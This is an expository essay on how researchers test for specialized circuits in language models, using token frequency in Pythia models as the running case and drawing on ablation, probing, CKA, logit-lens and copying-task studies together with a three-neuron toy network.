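# Evidence for specialized circuits in neural networks: activation differences, ablation, structure and behaviour

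## What it means for a network to have a specialized circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. Developers train the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. Token frequency is how often a token occurs in the training text. In any such text, a few tokens are very common and most are rare. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted token frequencies in the public training text of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and sorted the tokens into frequency bands. The most common token in each band occurs roughly 3.5 times as often as the rarest.

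A network's activations differ between rare and common tokens. Training may have produced separate machinery for each, or a single mechanism may process all tokens and carry information about their frequency along with everything else. Both explanations predict many of the same observations, so telling them apart requires a careful definition of "specialized".

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. The list at each token position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a channel that all the model's components share, with each one reading from the stream, computing something, and adding its result back.

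Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both read from the residual stream and add to it. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, while an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, a word researchers also use for the values that a whole head or layer takes on a given input. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation multiplied by its own list of output weights, so a neuron with a large activation and zero output weights adds nothing.

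Each component adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any layer equals the initial numbers plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this point as central to this kind of analysis. Because the outputs are added, a component in layer 2 can directly influence one in layer 20. Researchers represent the model as a graph in which the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to another's input. These graphs are large. Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, has 80,581 edges in the version that Bayat Makou and colleagues use.

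A circuit is a subset of components and edges that reproduces most of the model's performance on some task. Which circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, choose the edges and score the result. Copying is a well-known example. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a text that says a cat sat on a mat and then mentions the cat again. At the second "cat", an "induction head" attends to the word after the first "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". An earlier head, which attends to the immediately preceding token, supplies the information the induction head needs to locate that word. The two heads and the edge between them form a small circuit. The copying rule doesn't depend on how common the words are, so copying is a natural case for testing whether the network treats rare words separately anyway.

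Ablation means removing a part's contribution and observing what happens to the output. Researchers replace the part's activation with zero (zero ablation), with an average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with the value it takes on some other input (resample ablation). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses zero ablation, the simplest of the three, and sets only the chosen neurons to zero at every token position except the first.

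### Three claims behind one word

The weakest claim is that a part responds more to rare inputs than to common ones. This is called selectivity, and measuring it only requires recording activations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and AI interpretability, warn that finding which parts are active during a task establishes only a correlation. In their example, regions of the prefrontal cortex are active while people deceive, but neuroscientists still debate whether those regions are causally important for deception. Millière and Buckner use the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

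Recording activations cannot establish the stronger claim that the network depends on the part more for rare inputs than for common ones. Testing that claim requires intervening on the part and comparing how much performance drops on each kind of input.

The claim that a different mechanism handles rare inputs goes further still. Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosophy of science, define a mechanism as a set of parts, what those parts do and how they fit together. By that definition, two mechanisms could do the same thing with different parts, or they could follow different rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a clear case of different rules by training small transformers on prompts that begin with a cue token. Under one cue, the model must copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorized in training,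 so two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

Their standard for genuine specialization by frequency band requires that a circuit found on one band work poorly on others, that removing band-specific parts harm that band in particular, and that the internal states differ in a way tied to distinct causal pathways. This standard is reasonable for the claim about mechanisms but far too strict for the claim about selectivity, which is one reason two researchers can look at the same network and disagree about whether it is specialized.

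### One function, three networks

A network with three neurons is enough to pull the claims apart. Its input has two parts. The signal *a* is 1 if the thing to detect is present and 0 if it is absent. The marker *f* is 1 for rare inputs and 0 for common ones. The correct answer is "yes" whenever *a* is 1, so frequency is irrelevant to the task. The three hidden units are:

- h1 = a
- h2 = a·f, active only when the signal is present and the input is rare
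- h3 = a·(1−f), active only when the signal is present and the input is common

Standard neurons that turn negative sums into zero compute h2 from a + f − 1 and h3 from a − f.

Network 1 outputs h1, Network 2 outputs h2 + h3, and Network 3 outputs half of h1 plus half of (h2 + h3). In all three, an output above 0.4 counts as "yes".

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output of each network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
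| Rare, signal present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Common, signal present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare, signal absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common, signal absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table holds for all three networks, so a researcher who recorded every activation on every possible input could not tell them apart. She would correctly find that h2 is perfectly selective, responding to rare inputs and never to common ones. If she concluded that the network relies on h2 for rare inputs, she would be right about network 2, half right about network 3, and wrong about network 1, where h2 feeds into nothing.

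Behavioural tests don't distinguish the three networks, because all three answer every input correctly, whether rare or common. One shared mechanism should produce equal accuracy, but network 2 achieves it with two separate routes. Millière and Buckner make the same point about benchmarks in general, that the mapping from inputs to outputs is insufficient evidence about the mechanism in between.

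Zero ablation distinguishes the networks. When the signal is absent, every unit is already at zero, so ablation can change the output only when the signal is present. Each cell below gives the output on a rare input, then on a common one.

| Units removed | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| h1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| h2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 |
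| h3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0.5 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 |

Removing h2 has no effect on network 1, but it makes network 2 miss every rare signal without affecting how it handles common inputs. Removing h3 from network 2 does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Network 2 therefore satisfies the claim about need. It also has separate parts for rare and common inputs, although both follow the same rule of passing the signal along.

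Removing one unit at a time can mislead a researcher studying network 3. Removing h1 alone leaves an output of 0.5 on every input, and removing h2 alone leaves 0.5 on rare inputs. Both outputs are above the threshold, so a researcher who tested the units separately and counted correct answers would find that neither matters. But removing both drops the output on rare inputs to 0, while common inputs keep 0.5 from h3 and still get the right answer. On rare inputs, h1 and h2 work like an OR gate, since either is enough to keep the output above the threshold. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that circuit-finding methods which work by knocking out connections cannot fully recover such gates. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the same warning about pretrained models, where several pathways may each suffice. Real networks can be even harder to test, because some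 attention heads contribute more after a researcher removes others, which no unit in network 3 does.

Part of the problem with network 3 comes from scoring answers as right or wrong. Removing h2 halves the raw output on rare inputs, and a researcher who tracked that output would notice the drop.

Network 3 also contains two complete circuits with no unit in common: h1 alone, and h2 together with h3. Either gives 0.5 whenever the signal is present, so it answers every input correctly. Two searches could easily return different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialization for circuits from different frequency bands that differ like this with no detectable difference in what they compute.

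How a unit is removed can also change the conclusion. Suppose that half of all inputs carry the signal and one input in a hundred is rare. The average value of h3 is then 0.495. If h3 is replaced with that average in network 2, the output never falls below 0.495, so the network answers "yes" to everything. Its mistakes now fall on inputs without the signal, equally in both bands. Mean ablation therefore makes h3 look equally necessary for rare and common inputs, although zero ablation of the same network made it look necessary only for common ones. The results differ because the average came from a population in which common inputs dominate, which is a risk in any study of frequency that averages over natural text.

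A unit can also be necessary for one kind of input without being selective for it. If we cut the connection from h2 to the output in network 3, the output becomes half of h1 plus half of h3. Every answer is still correct, with an output of 0.5 on rare signals and 1 on common ones. h1 responds identically to both, but it is necessary only for the rare signals, because h3 is enough to produce the correct answer on common ones. A search for important units that considered only selective ones would miss h1.

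In a network this small, we can answer the question by looking at the weights. The weights from h1, h2 and h3 to the output are (1, 0, 0) in network 1, (0, 1, 1) in network 2 and (½, ½, ½) in network 3. On a rare signal, h2's contribution to the output (its activation times its weight) is therefore 0 in network 1, 1 in network 2 and ½ in network 3.

The weights also show why behaviour could never have decided the question. On every input h1 equals h2 + h3, so any set of weights of the form (t, 1−t, 1−t) computes the same function. Network 1 has t = 1, network 2 has t = 0, and a continuous range of networks between them has the same activations and outputs. Removing h2 leaves an output of t on rare signals, and removing h1 leaves 1−t on all signals, so neither removal changes an answer when t is between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a network has separate machinery for rare inputs to a degree set by t.

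We can read the answer off the weights here because the hidden units feed straight into the output. In a transformer, a neuron's contribution enters the residual stream, where dozens of later components may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real transformer blocks also include normalization steps and further nonlinearities, which the additive picture leaves out. Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write down a complete mathematical description of a language model without explaining anything about why it behaves as it does in a particular context.

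That leaves intervention, and network 3 showed that a thorough test has to remove parts in combination. Three units make three pairs to test. Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, which make 73,536 pairs, not counting triples or combinations that include parts of an MLP.

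## Activations that differ between rare and common tokens

Recording activations avoids the need to test combinations of components, because one pass over a text captures every head, neuron and layer. Researchers have used this method to find activation differences related to token frequency in models of many sizes, though a single mechanism shared by rare and common tokens would also produce most of these differences.

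### A direction that tracks frequency

A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. An unembedding matrix holds a second list for every token. To score a candidate next token, the model multiplies that token's unembedding list, entry by entry, with the final state of the residual stream and adds up the results. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its position along a direction in that space is a weighted sum of its entries. Researchers can therefore test whether some direction orders the tokens by how common they are.

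In the LessWrong forum post *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, Sean Osier fitted such a direction in 20 models with between 10 million and 70 billion parameters. Most developers don't release their training text, so Osier counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, instead. Osier then rotated each embedding matrix onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated axes ordered by how much the tokens vary along them. Osier ran a separate regression for each component against the logarithm of the token counts, and kept the components that passed a significance test corrected for the number of regressions. A final regression assigned weights to these components, and the frequency direction is their weighted sum.

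The correlation between a token's position along this direction and its log frequency is typically about 0.9, so the direction accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in log frequency. The correlation was weakest in the CodeGemma models, whose training text is mostly code and probably resembles OpenWebText least.

The regressions used no held-out test tokens, which matters little for a large model. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so a regression on pure noise would reach a correlation of only about 0.12. The lack of a test set matters more for the two small character-level models that Osier trained on Shakespeare to check the method against exact counts. They produced the highest correlation, but each has fewer than a hundred tokens, so chance alone could produce a much higher correlation than in GPT-2 Small. The regressions also cover the whole vocabulary, including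 word fragments, punctuation and capitalized names. Rare and common tokens differ in type as well as frequency, so the direction may partly reflect token type.

Osier also added multiples of the direction to GPT-2 Small's final state, just before the unembedding. Pushing toward rare tokens changed one completion from "Paris" to "Cologne", and pushing toward common ones changed it to "London" and then to "New". These changes took much larger multiples than steering with other directions usually needs, and Osier concluded that the model makes little use of the frequency direction. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. Only one matrix multiplication remains at that point, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens' unembedding vectors lie along the direction. It can't show whether earlier layers use frequency information, because they had already run when the vector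 was added.

### Why one mechanism would still encode frequency

Next-token training rewards a model for knowing how common each token is. Suppose a model had to guess the next token without any context. If token *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the training text and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the average loss is

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the best score for token *i* is log pᵢ plus a constant. That score is also the product of the token's unembedding vector uᵢ and the model's final state x. Without context, x is the same every time, so for every token

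uᵢ · x = log pᵢ + constant

The vector x is therefore a direction along which the unembedding vectors line up by log frequency, which is the pattern Osier's regressions found. A real model does see context, but base rates still help whenever the context leaves several tokens open. A token that occurs 3.5 times as often as another, the width of one frequency band in the Pythia study, needs a score about 1.25 higher. One multiplication supplies this for every token, rare or common. (Osier suspects that the direction matters less as a baseline than for storing which token tends to follow which.)

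Common tokens supply most of the training loss, so a model gains a lot by predicting them correctly. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that larger vocabularies lowered a model's loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest, but overall loss still fell. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons" that they believe influence how uncertain a model's predictions are.

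Base rates explain the direction in the unembedding. Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the unembedding, so the direction appears in both. Surprisingly, Osier also found it in the input embeddings of models with separate matrices, sometimes more strongly than in their unembeddings.

A likely reason is that when the input embedding is separate from the unembedding, training updates a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. The five frequency bands in the Pythia study span a ratio of about 3.5⁵, or 525, so the most common tokens receive about 500 times as many updates as the rarest. A reader suggested to Osier that "rareness" may be only the absence of every other feature, in vectors that training has hardly changed. Osier agreed about tokens that occur once or twice, which were outliers in the Shakespeare model. The reader's argument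 doesn't apply to the unembedding, where even a token that never occurs receives updates, because the loss lowers the score of every incorrect token.

Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can widen the gap between rare and common tokens when developers apply it to embeddings. A rare token's vector shrinks between its few updates, while frequent updates keep restoring a common token's vector. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 increased the average training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068, but the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163 when they counted every token type equally.

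They measured loss, not the length of the embeddings, so the shrinkage is inferred. They do cite earlier work on classifiers in which frequent classes end up with longer weight vectors. At their settings the effect would be moderate, since an embedding that received no updates would keep about 78% of its length over the 10,000 training steps. Their models had nearly memorized the reviews, with training accuracy close to 99%, so a model trained on each text only once may behave differently.

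### Rare words in BERT

An earlier result shows how differences in the text itself can look like differences in how a model treats rare and common words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, studied BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in masked words. BERT's later layers give the same word a different vector in every sentence. The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of 1,000 words a vector represented, using one training example per word. The classifiers were wrong 3% of the time on words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training text, and 40% of the time on words that occurred more than 10 million times.

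The vectors for common words were also more spread out. The radius of the smallest ball enclosing ten of a word's vectors correlated with log frequency at 0.63. But common words tend to have more meanings and appear in more kinds of sentence. The classifiers misidentified 34% of words with more than ten dictionary senses, against 4% of words with one. A mechanism that blends every word with its surroundings would spread the vectors of common words more widely just because their surroundings vary more.

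The spread also distorts cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. People rated "alcohol" and "chemistry" 3.6 out of 10 for similarity, and "eliminate" and "out" 4.4. Zhou and colleagues used BERT's vectors to predict these ratings and got 5.8 for the first pair, where each word's vectors have a small spread, and 0.76 for the second, where the spread is large. Comparing rare words with common ones by cosine similarity can therefore partly measure this spread.

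### Probes and their controls

The classifiers in the BERT study are probes, small models that researchers train on another network's activations without changing that network. A linear probe for frequency band takes an activation x, computes a score w · x + c for each band, and picks the band with the highest score. Each band has its own weights w and constant c. Researchers train the probe on part of the data, and if it does better than guessing on the rest, the activations contain information about frequency in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

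Bayat Makou and colleagues probed five Pythia models to predict which of five frequency bands a token came from. Guessing would score 0.20. The ranges below cover all five models.

| Activations the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.46–0.54 |
| MLP outputs, best layer | 0.55–0.68 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.59–0.74 |

A single direction in the residual stream explained up to 79% of the variation in frequency, much like Osier's direction in the embeddings. Averaged over layers, 62% to 68% of MLP neurons, depending on the model, received inputs that differed between bands at the 1% significance level. Such widespread selectivity fits poorly with a small module dedicated to rare words, although differences can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

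They also estimated how many bits of information the activations contain about a token's frequency band, after compressing the activations to ten dimensions. Identifying one of five equally likely bands takes 2.32 bits, and the activations contained between 0.73 and 1.16 at their peak, depending on the model. The largest increase, between 0.69 and 1.08 bits, came at the embedding layer, so most of the measured information is present before any attention head or MLP has acted. Some of this information is almost unavoidable, because a copying task requires the network to keep track of which token to copy, and each token has a fixed frequency, so any layer that still identifies the token also determines its frequency.

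Beating chance is weak evidence if the probe can memorize the labels. The four bands matched for word length contain 2,812 tokens, and the residual stream of Pythia-1.4b has 2,048 dimensions. A linear rule with that many inputs can typically fit any yes-or-no labelling of about 4,000 points. If the same tokens appear in both the training and the test sequences, a probe could score well by learning which token belongs to which band. A probe on embeddings avoids this problem if each token appears only once in the data.

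*A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval* (2021) notes in its review of work on probes that Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this kind of problem. For frequency, a control task would assign the tokens to five groups at random and train the same probe to predict the groups. The probe could succeed only by memorizing the assignments, so the evidence would be how far the real probe outscores the control. The comparison would also help interpret the trend across model sizes. Accuracy in the residual stream rises from 0.59 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the largest, but the width of the stream also rises from 512 to 2,048, which gives the probe more dimensions to use.

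A control task can't show whether a probe is detecting frequency or some other real difference between the bands. Rare tokens are longer on average and more often capitalized, so a probe could succeed by detecting names. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore kept only lowercase standalone words in unaccented Latin letters and drew 703 tokens per band, with the same mix of word lengths in each. The rarest band had only 97 lowercase tokens left, too few to match, but their representational analyses still include it. Word length, or something correlated with it, may account for part of the probes' accuracy.

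### Information that the network does not use

A probe can succeed on information that never reaches the output, as a probe on h2 would in network 1 of the three-neuron example.

Probes can also detect a grammatical property in trained language models that did not need it for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a verb or whether its subject is singular, with models whose task did not. Probing accuracy was similar in both cases, even when they trained the word embeddings from scratch, so the property had not simply come from pretrained embeddings.

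*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from the model's representations and measuring how much the word predictions changed. A conventional probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property changed the predictions. The equivalent test for frequency would subtract each activation's component along the frequency direction and compare how much worse the predictions become for rare and common tokens. Even a large effect would not show that the two groups have separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism that adjusts every token's score by its base rate also uses frequency.

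Information that seems unused at one position may also be useful at a later one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin et al., 2026) estimates how much individual features influence tokens further ahead.

The size of a difference in activations can also be misleading. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, and varied how complex each feature was, when training introduced it and how often it occurred. Simple features and those learned early took up more of the representation, and a feature's frequency also affected how strongly the network represented it. But these properties made little difference to each feature's role in the computation.

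Suppose the output of a network is s + t, where s and t are independent and each is either 1 or −1. One neuron's activation is 10s, with an output weight of 0.1, and another's is t, with an output weight of 1. The output depends equally on s and t, but s accounts for about 99% (100/101) of the variance in the activations.

Lampinen et al. (2025), in *Representation biases*, attribute part of the pattern to learning order, since networks tend to learn simple features first. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The finding about prevalence is the most relevant to token frequency, because features that mainly accompany common tokens may dominate the activations without contributing more to the network's computation. A researcher who ranked directions by variance would tend to find those features first, and could mistake the weak representation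 of other features for a sign that the network does not use them.

### Comparing a circuit with the full model

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations. A researcher runs the same inputs through two networks, centres the activations, and computes for each network a table of how similar every pair of inputs is. With entries K and L in the two tables,

CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² · ΣL²)

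where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves it unchanged.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared full Pythia models with the same models restricted to one of their extracted circuits, on the same inputs. The median CKA was at least 0.98 in the four smaller models and 0.93 in Pythia-1.4b. In models above 70 million parameters, the layers with many selective neurons in the full model also tended to have many in the circuit (selectivity correlations of 0.84 to 0.99). Neither measure compares rare tokens with common ones. Restricting the model to a circuit removed less than 10% of the information about frequency band.

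The figures support the researchers' conclusion that the differences between bands already exist in the full model, and rule out circuit extraction as their cause. The researchers also count each measure as independent support for phantom specialization, which is harder to accept. If a model did have separate machinery for rare words, a good circuit for those words would include it and would also match the full model closely.

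CKA can also miss differences that matter. In the s + t example, deleting t leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original network, although the network has lost half of what it computes. Networks 1, 2 and 3 of the earlier example have identical activations, so the CKA between any two of them would be exactly 1. The information that distinguishes frequency bands in the Pythia models occupies at most 32 dimensions, so CKA could easily miss it because high-variance directions dominate the measure.

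Their only CKA comparison between bands uses the embeddings and gives much lower values, from 0.45 to 0.69. The bands contain different tokens, so there is no natural way to pair tokens across them. Neighbouring bands were also no more alike than distant ones. Without a score for two random samples from the same band, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from frequency.

### Predictions for rare tokens settle later

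Bayat Makou and colleagues do attribute one difference to token frequency. On the copying task, the model's prediction reaches its final form 78% to 90% of the way through its layers when the tokens are rare, and 61% to 72% of the way through when they are common.

They measured settling depth with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. This gives a provisional prediction at every layer, and the settling depth is the layer where that prediction reaches the final one. The method assumes that intermediate layers store information in a format the unembedding can decode. If they stored rare tokens in some other format until late in the network, the logit lens would show a delay even though the information was already present.

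The tuned lens corrects for differences in format by applying a trained translation at each layer, which turns the activation h into h + Wh + b. Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b to bring the provisional prediction as close as possible to the final one. The table gives the difference in settling depth between the low and very high bands, as a fraction of each model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
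|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 0.111 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 0.277 | 0.209 |

The delay persists in every model, so a format mismatch is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers trained the translations on random token sequences rather than copying prompts, which may have affected the translations' calibration. In Pythia-1.4b, the delay is five to seven layers, depending on the lens.

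A mechanism shared by rare and common tokens could produce such a delay. The low and very high bands are three steps apart, a frequency ratio of about 43, so a rare answer starts with a score about 3.8 lower from base rates alone. If copying adds one unit per layer to the right answer's score, regardless of the answer's frequency, the rare answer will overtake the same competitor about four layers later. The rate of one unit per layer is hypothetical, and Bayat Makou and colleagues do not establish the cause of the delay. They found that the length of a token's embedding does not predict its settling depth, and that late MLPs contribute slightly more to rare answers.

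An extra processing stage for rare words in the later layers would also delay them. One piece of evidence against such a stage is that the division of work between attention and MLPs shifts by only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points across bands in the four larger models. However, different heads or neurons could process rare and common tokens without changing these totals.

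## Equal performance on rare and common tokens

Predictions for rare tokens settle later in the network but can still be correct, so a model that is equally accurate on rare and common tokens may process them differently. "Behavioural invariance" can mean that accuracy stays the same when the input tokens become rarer, or that the output stays the same when a researcher changes something inside the model. The first is easier to test because it requires only inputs and answers.

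### From arithmetic to copying

Early evidence suggested that models perform much better on common terms than on rare ones. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-style models a few worked examples of tasks such as arithmetic or unit conversion, followed by a new problem. The models had learned from the Pile, the same public text collection as the Pythia models, so the researchers could compare accuracy with how often the terms in each problem occurred in training. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common 10% of terms than for the least common 10%.

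Memorization could explain much of that gap. Text that mentions the number 24 often probably also contains more sums and products involving 24, so a model can memorize more of the answers. A 2025 study by Merullo and others, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, links frequency to stored facts too. In it, two language models represented a factual relation in a simple linear form only if its subject and object had occurred together often enough in training.

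A cleaner test uses a task whose answers the model can't have memorized. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Literal Sequence Copying. The model reads a sequence of random tokens in which a pattern appears once in full and then again without its last token, which the model has to predict. For example, the correct answer for A B C D … A B C is D. Because the tokens are random, the sequence is very unlikely to occur in the training text.

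The rule is to find the earlier occurrence of the pattern and repeat the token that followed it. If we replaced every token in the prompt with a different one, the correct answer would simply be the replacement for D. In symbols,

f(π(x)) = π(f(x))

where x is the prompt, f(x) is the correct answer and π is any one-to-one replacement of tokens. Swapping common tokens for rare ones is one such replacement, so the rule doesn't depend on frequency.

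A model that has learned to copy may not copy all tokens equally well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Niu and colleagues quote their claim that models complete such patterns "regardless of what A and B are", and set out to test it.

### Two results on the same task

Niu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used each token's index in the tokenizer's vocabulary to estimate its frequency, because counting tokens in the training text would have taken a lot of computation. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces of text, so tokens with a low index tend to be more frequent. They divided the vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 tokens and built each prompt from a single range.

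Accuracy fell as the index rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 in the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the largest. The researchers concluded that copying depends on token statistics and is therefore not a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on any input.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same task and reached a different conclusion. Each of their prompts contains a five-token prefix, the target, ten other tokens and the prefix again, all from the same frequency band. Accuracy in Pythia-70m rose from 30.1% on the low band to 67.0% on the very high band. But the four larger models scored at least 92.9% on every band, and frequency had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy.

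| | Niu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of frequency | Index in the vocabulary | Count in the training text |
| Tokens | Any token in the index range | Lowercase whole words, matched for length |
| Rarest tokens | Included | Left out of the main comparison |
| Comparison | Correlation over 51 index ranges | Rank test on four bands and a control |
| Larger models | Less accurate on rarer tokens | No significant difference |

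The results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much. If accuracy dropped steadily from 99.5% to 98.5% across the 51 ranges, the correlation would be close to −1, though both figures are well above 92.9%. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that adding two worked examples to the prompt narrowed the accuracy gap between bands in their three largest models, so those models must have had some gap without them.

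The significance test could easily have missed a difference in accuracy between rare and common tokens. For each model, it ranks 15 scores, one for each of three random draws of tokens from every frequency band and from a control condition that mixes the bands. Pythia-70m produced a test statistic of 13.5, the highest possible for five groups of three, so its groups did not overlap. Even so, the corrected p-value was 0.036, not far below the 0.05 threshold. A larger model whose accuracy rose with frequency slightly less regularly might not have reached significance, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that accuracy is equal.

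The types of token in each index range may also explain part of the contrast. A range can include word fragments, numbers and capitalized names, and the answer to one example in *Illusion or Algorithm?* is the fragment "struction". A token with a low index isn't necessarily common, because later merges may absorb a fragment into longer tokens and leave it rare on its own. The models copied a control group of common whole words better than tokens from any index range, even the lowest. This suggests that token type matters as well as frequency, and matching the ranges for type would remove that part of the effect.

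The same model also copied much less accurately in one study than in the other. Pythia-160m scored between 45% and 60% on common words in Niu and colleagues' tests, but at least 92.9% on every frequency band in Bayat Makou and colleagues'. Frequency can't explain this gap, since even the rarer bands scored higher than Niu and colleagues' common words. The version of the model may be partly responsible. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the Pythia models trained on text with duplicates left in, because the versions trained without duplicates copied less well. Details of the setup changed this model's accuracy by more than 30 points, far more than frequency could have changed it within Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests.

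### One mechanism can be less accurate on rare tokens

Even a large difference in accuracy, like the one in Pythia-70m, doesn't require two mechanisms. An induction head gives each earlier position a match score and converts the scores into attention weights. Suppose that the correct position in a 21-token prompt has a score of s and the other 20 positions have a score of 0. The correct position then receives a weight of

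eˢ / (eˢ + 20)

which is 0.95 when s is 6 but only 0.50 when s is 3. Training updates the input vectors of rare tokens less often, so those tokens may well produce weaker matches. The same head would then copy them less reliably while following the same rule. (The scores here are hypothetical.)

The order in which models learn to copy tokens is consistent with this explanation. Niu and colleagues examined Pythia models saved throughout training and found that copying improved first on common tokens. The correlation between accuracy and index had a magnitude of about 0.95 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The gap was similar across model sizes. They infer that neither more training nor larger models would remove it. But common tokens receive more updates than rare ones throughout training, so we would also expect a lasting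 gap from one mechanism with weaker inputs for rare tokens.

Some dependence on frequency may be useful in ordinary text, because a repeated phrase doesn't always continue the same way and base rates help predict what comes next. Niu and colleagues' results are good evidence that models don't copy all tokens equally well, but don't show whether one circuit does all the copying.

### Different mechanisms can produce the same output

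The three-neuron networks showed that equal accuracy doesn't establish a single mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, looked for a similar case in pretrained models, which sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. They gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and always chose its most likely next token. About 82% of the sentences led to repetition, and these became the "natural" prompts. For each one, they built a copying prompt that contained the repeated phrase twice. Both prompts made the model produce the same repeating text, but its internal behaviour differed.

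The model was confident in the repeated phrase from the start with natural prompts, but with copying prompts its confidence began low and rose over the repetitions. Mahaut and Franzon also trained a mapping from each attention head's output to token predictions, to measure whether the head favoured the token that continued the cycle or the most likely alternative. Two heads favoured the cycle with both kinds of prompt, another only with natural prompts, and a fourth only with copying prompts. With natural prompts, many heads contributed a little to continuing the cycle, while with copying prompts most contributed almost nothing and a few favoured breaking it.

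They then sampled randomly from the model's more likely tokens. When the prompt already contained several repetitions, the model usually continued with the same phrase in the copying condition. In the natural condition, it kept repeating but often switched to a different phrase.

These differences are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than they first appear. Initial confidence with copying prompts is low partly because the baseline measurement covers a single copy of the phrase, when there is nothing yet to repeat. The effect of random sampling depends on the same probabilities as the confidence measure, so the two results aren't independent. Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate any heads, so they did not test whether the model needs different heads in each condition. The conditions also differed less in Pythia-70m, which relied heavily on the same two heads in both.

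Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a clearer case. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules, with at least 99% accuracy on new prompts for each. In six of those seven, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components, which could not have been inferred from accuracy alone.

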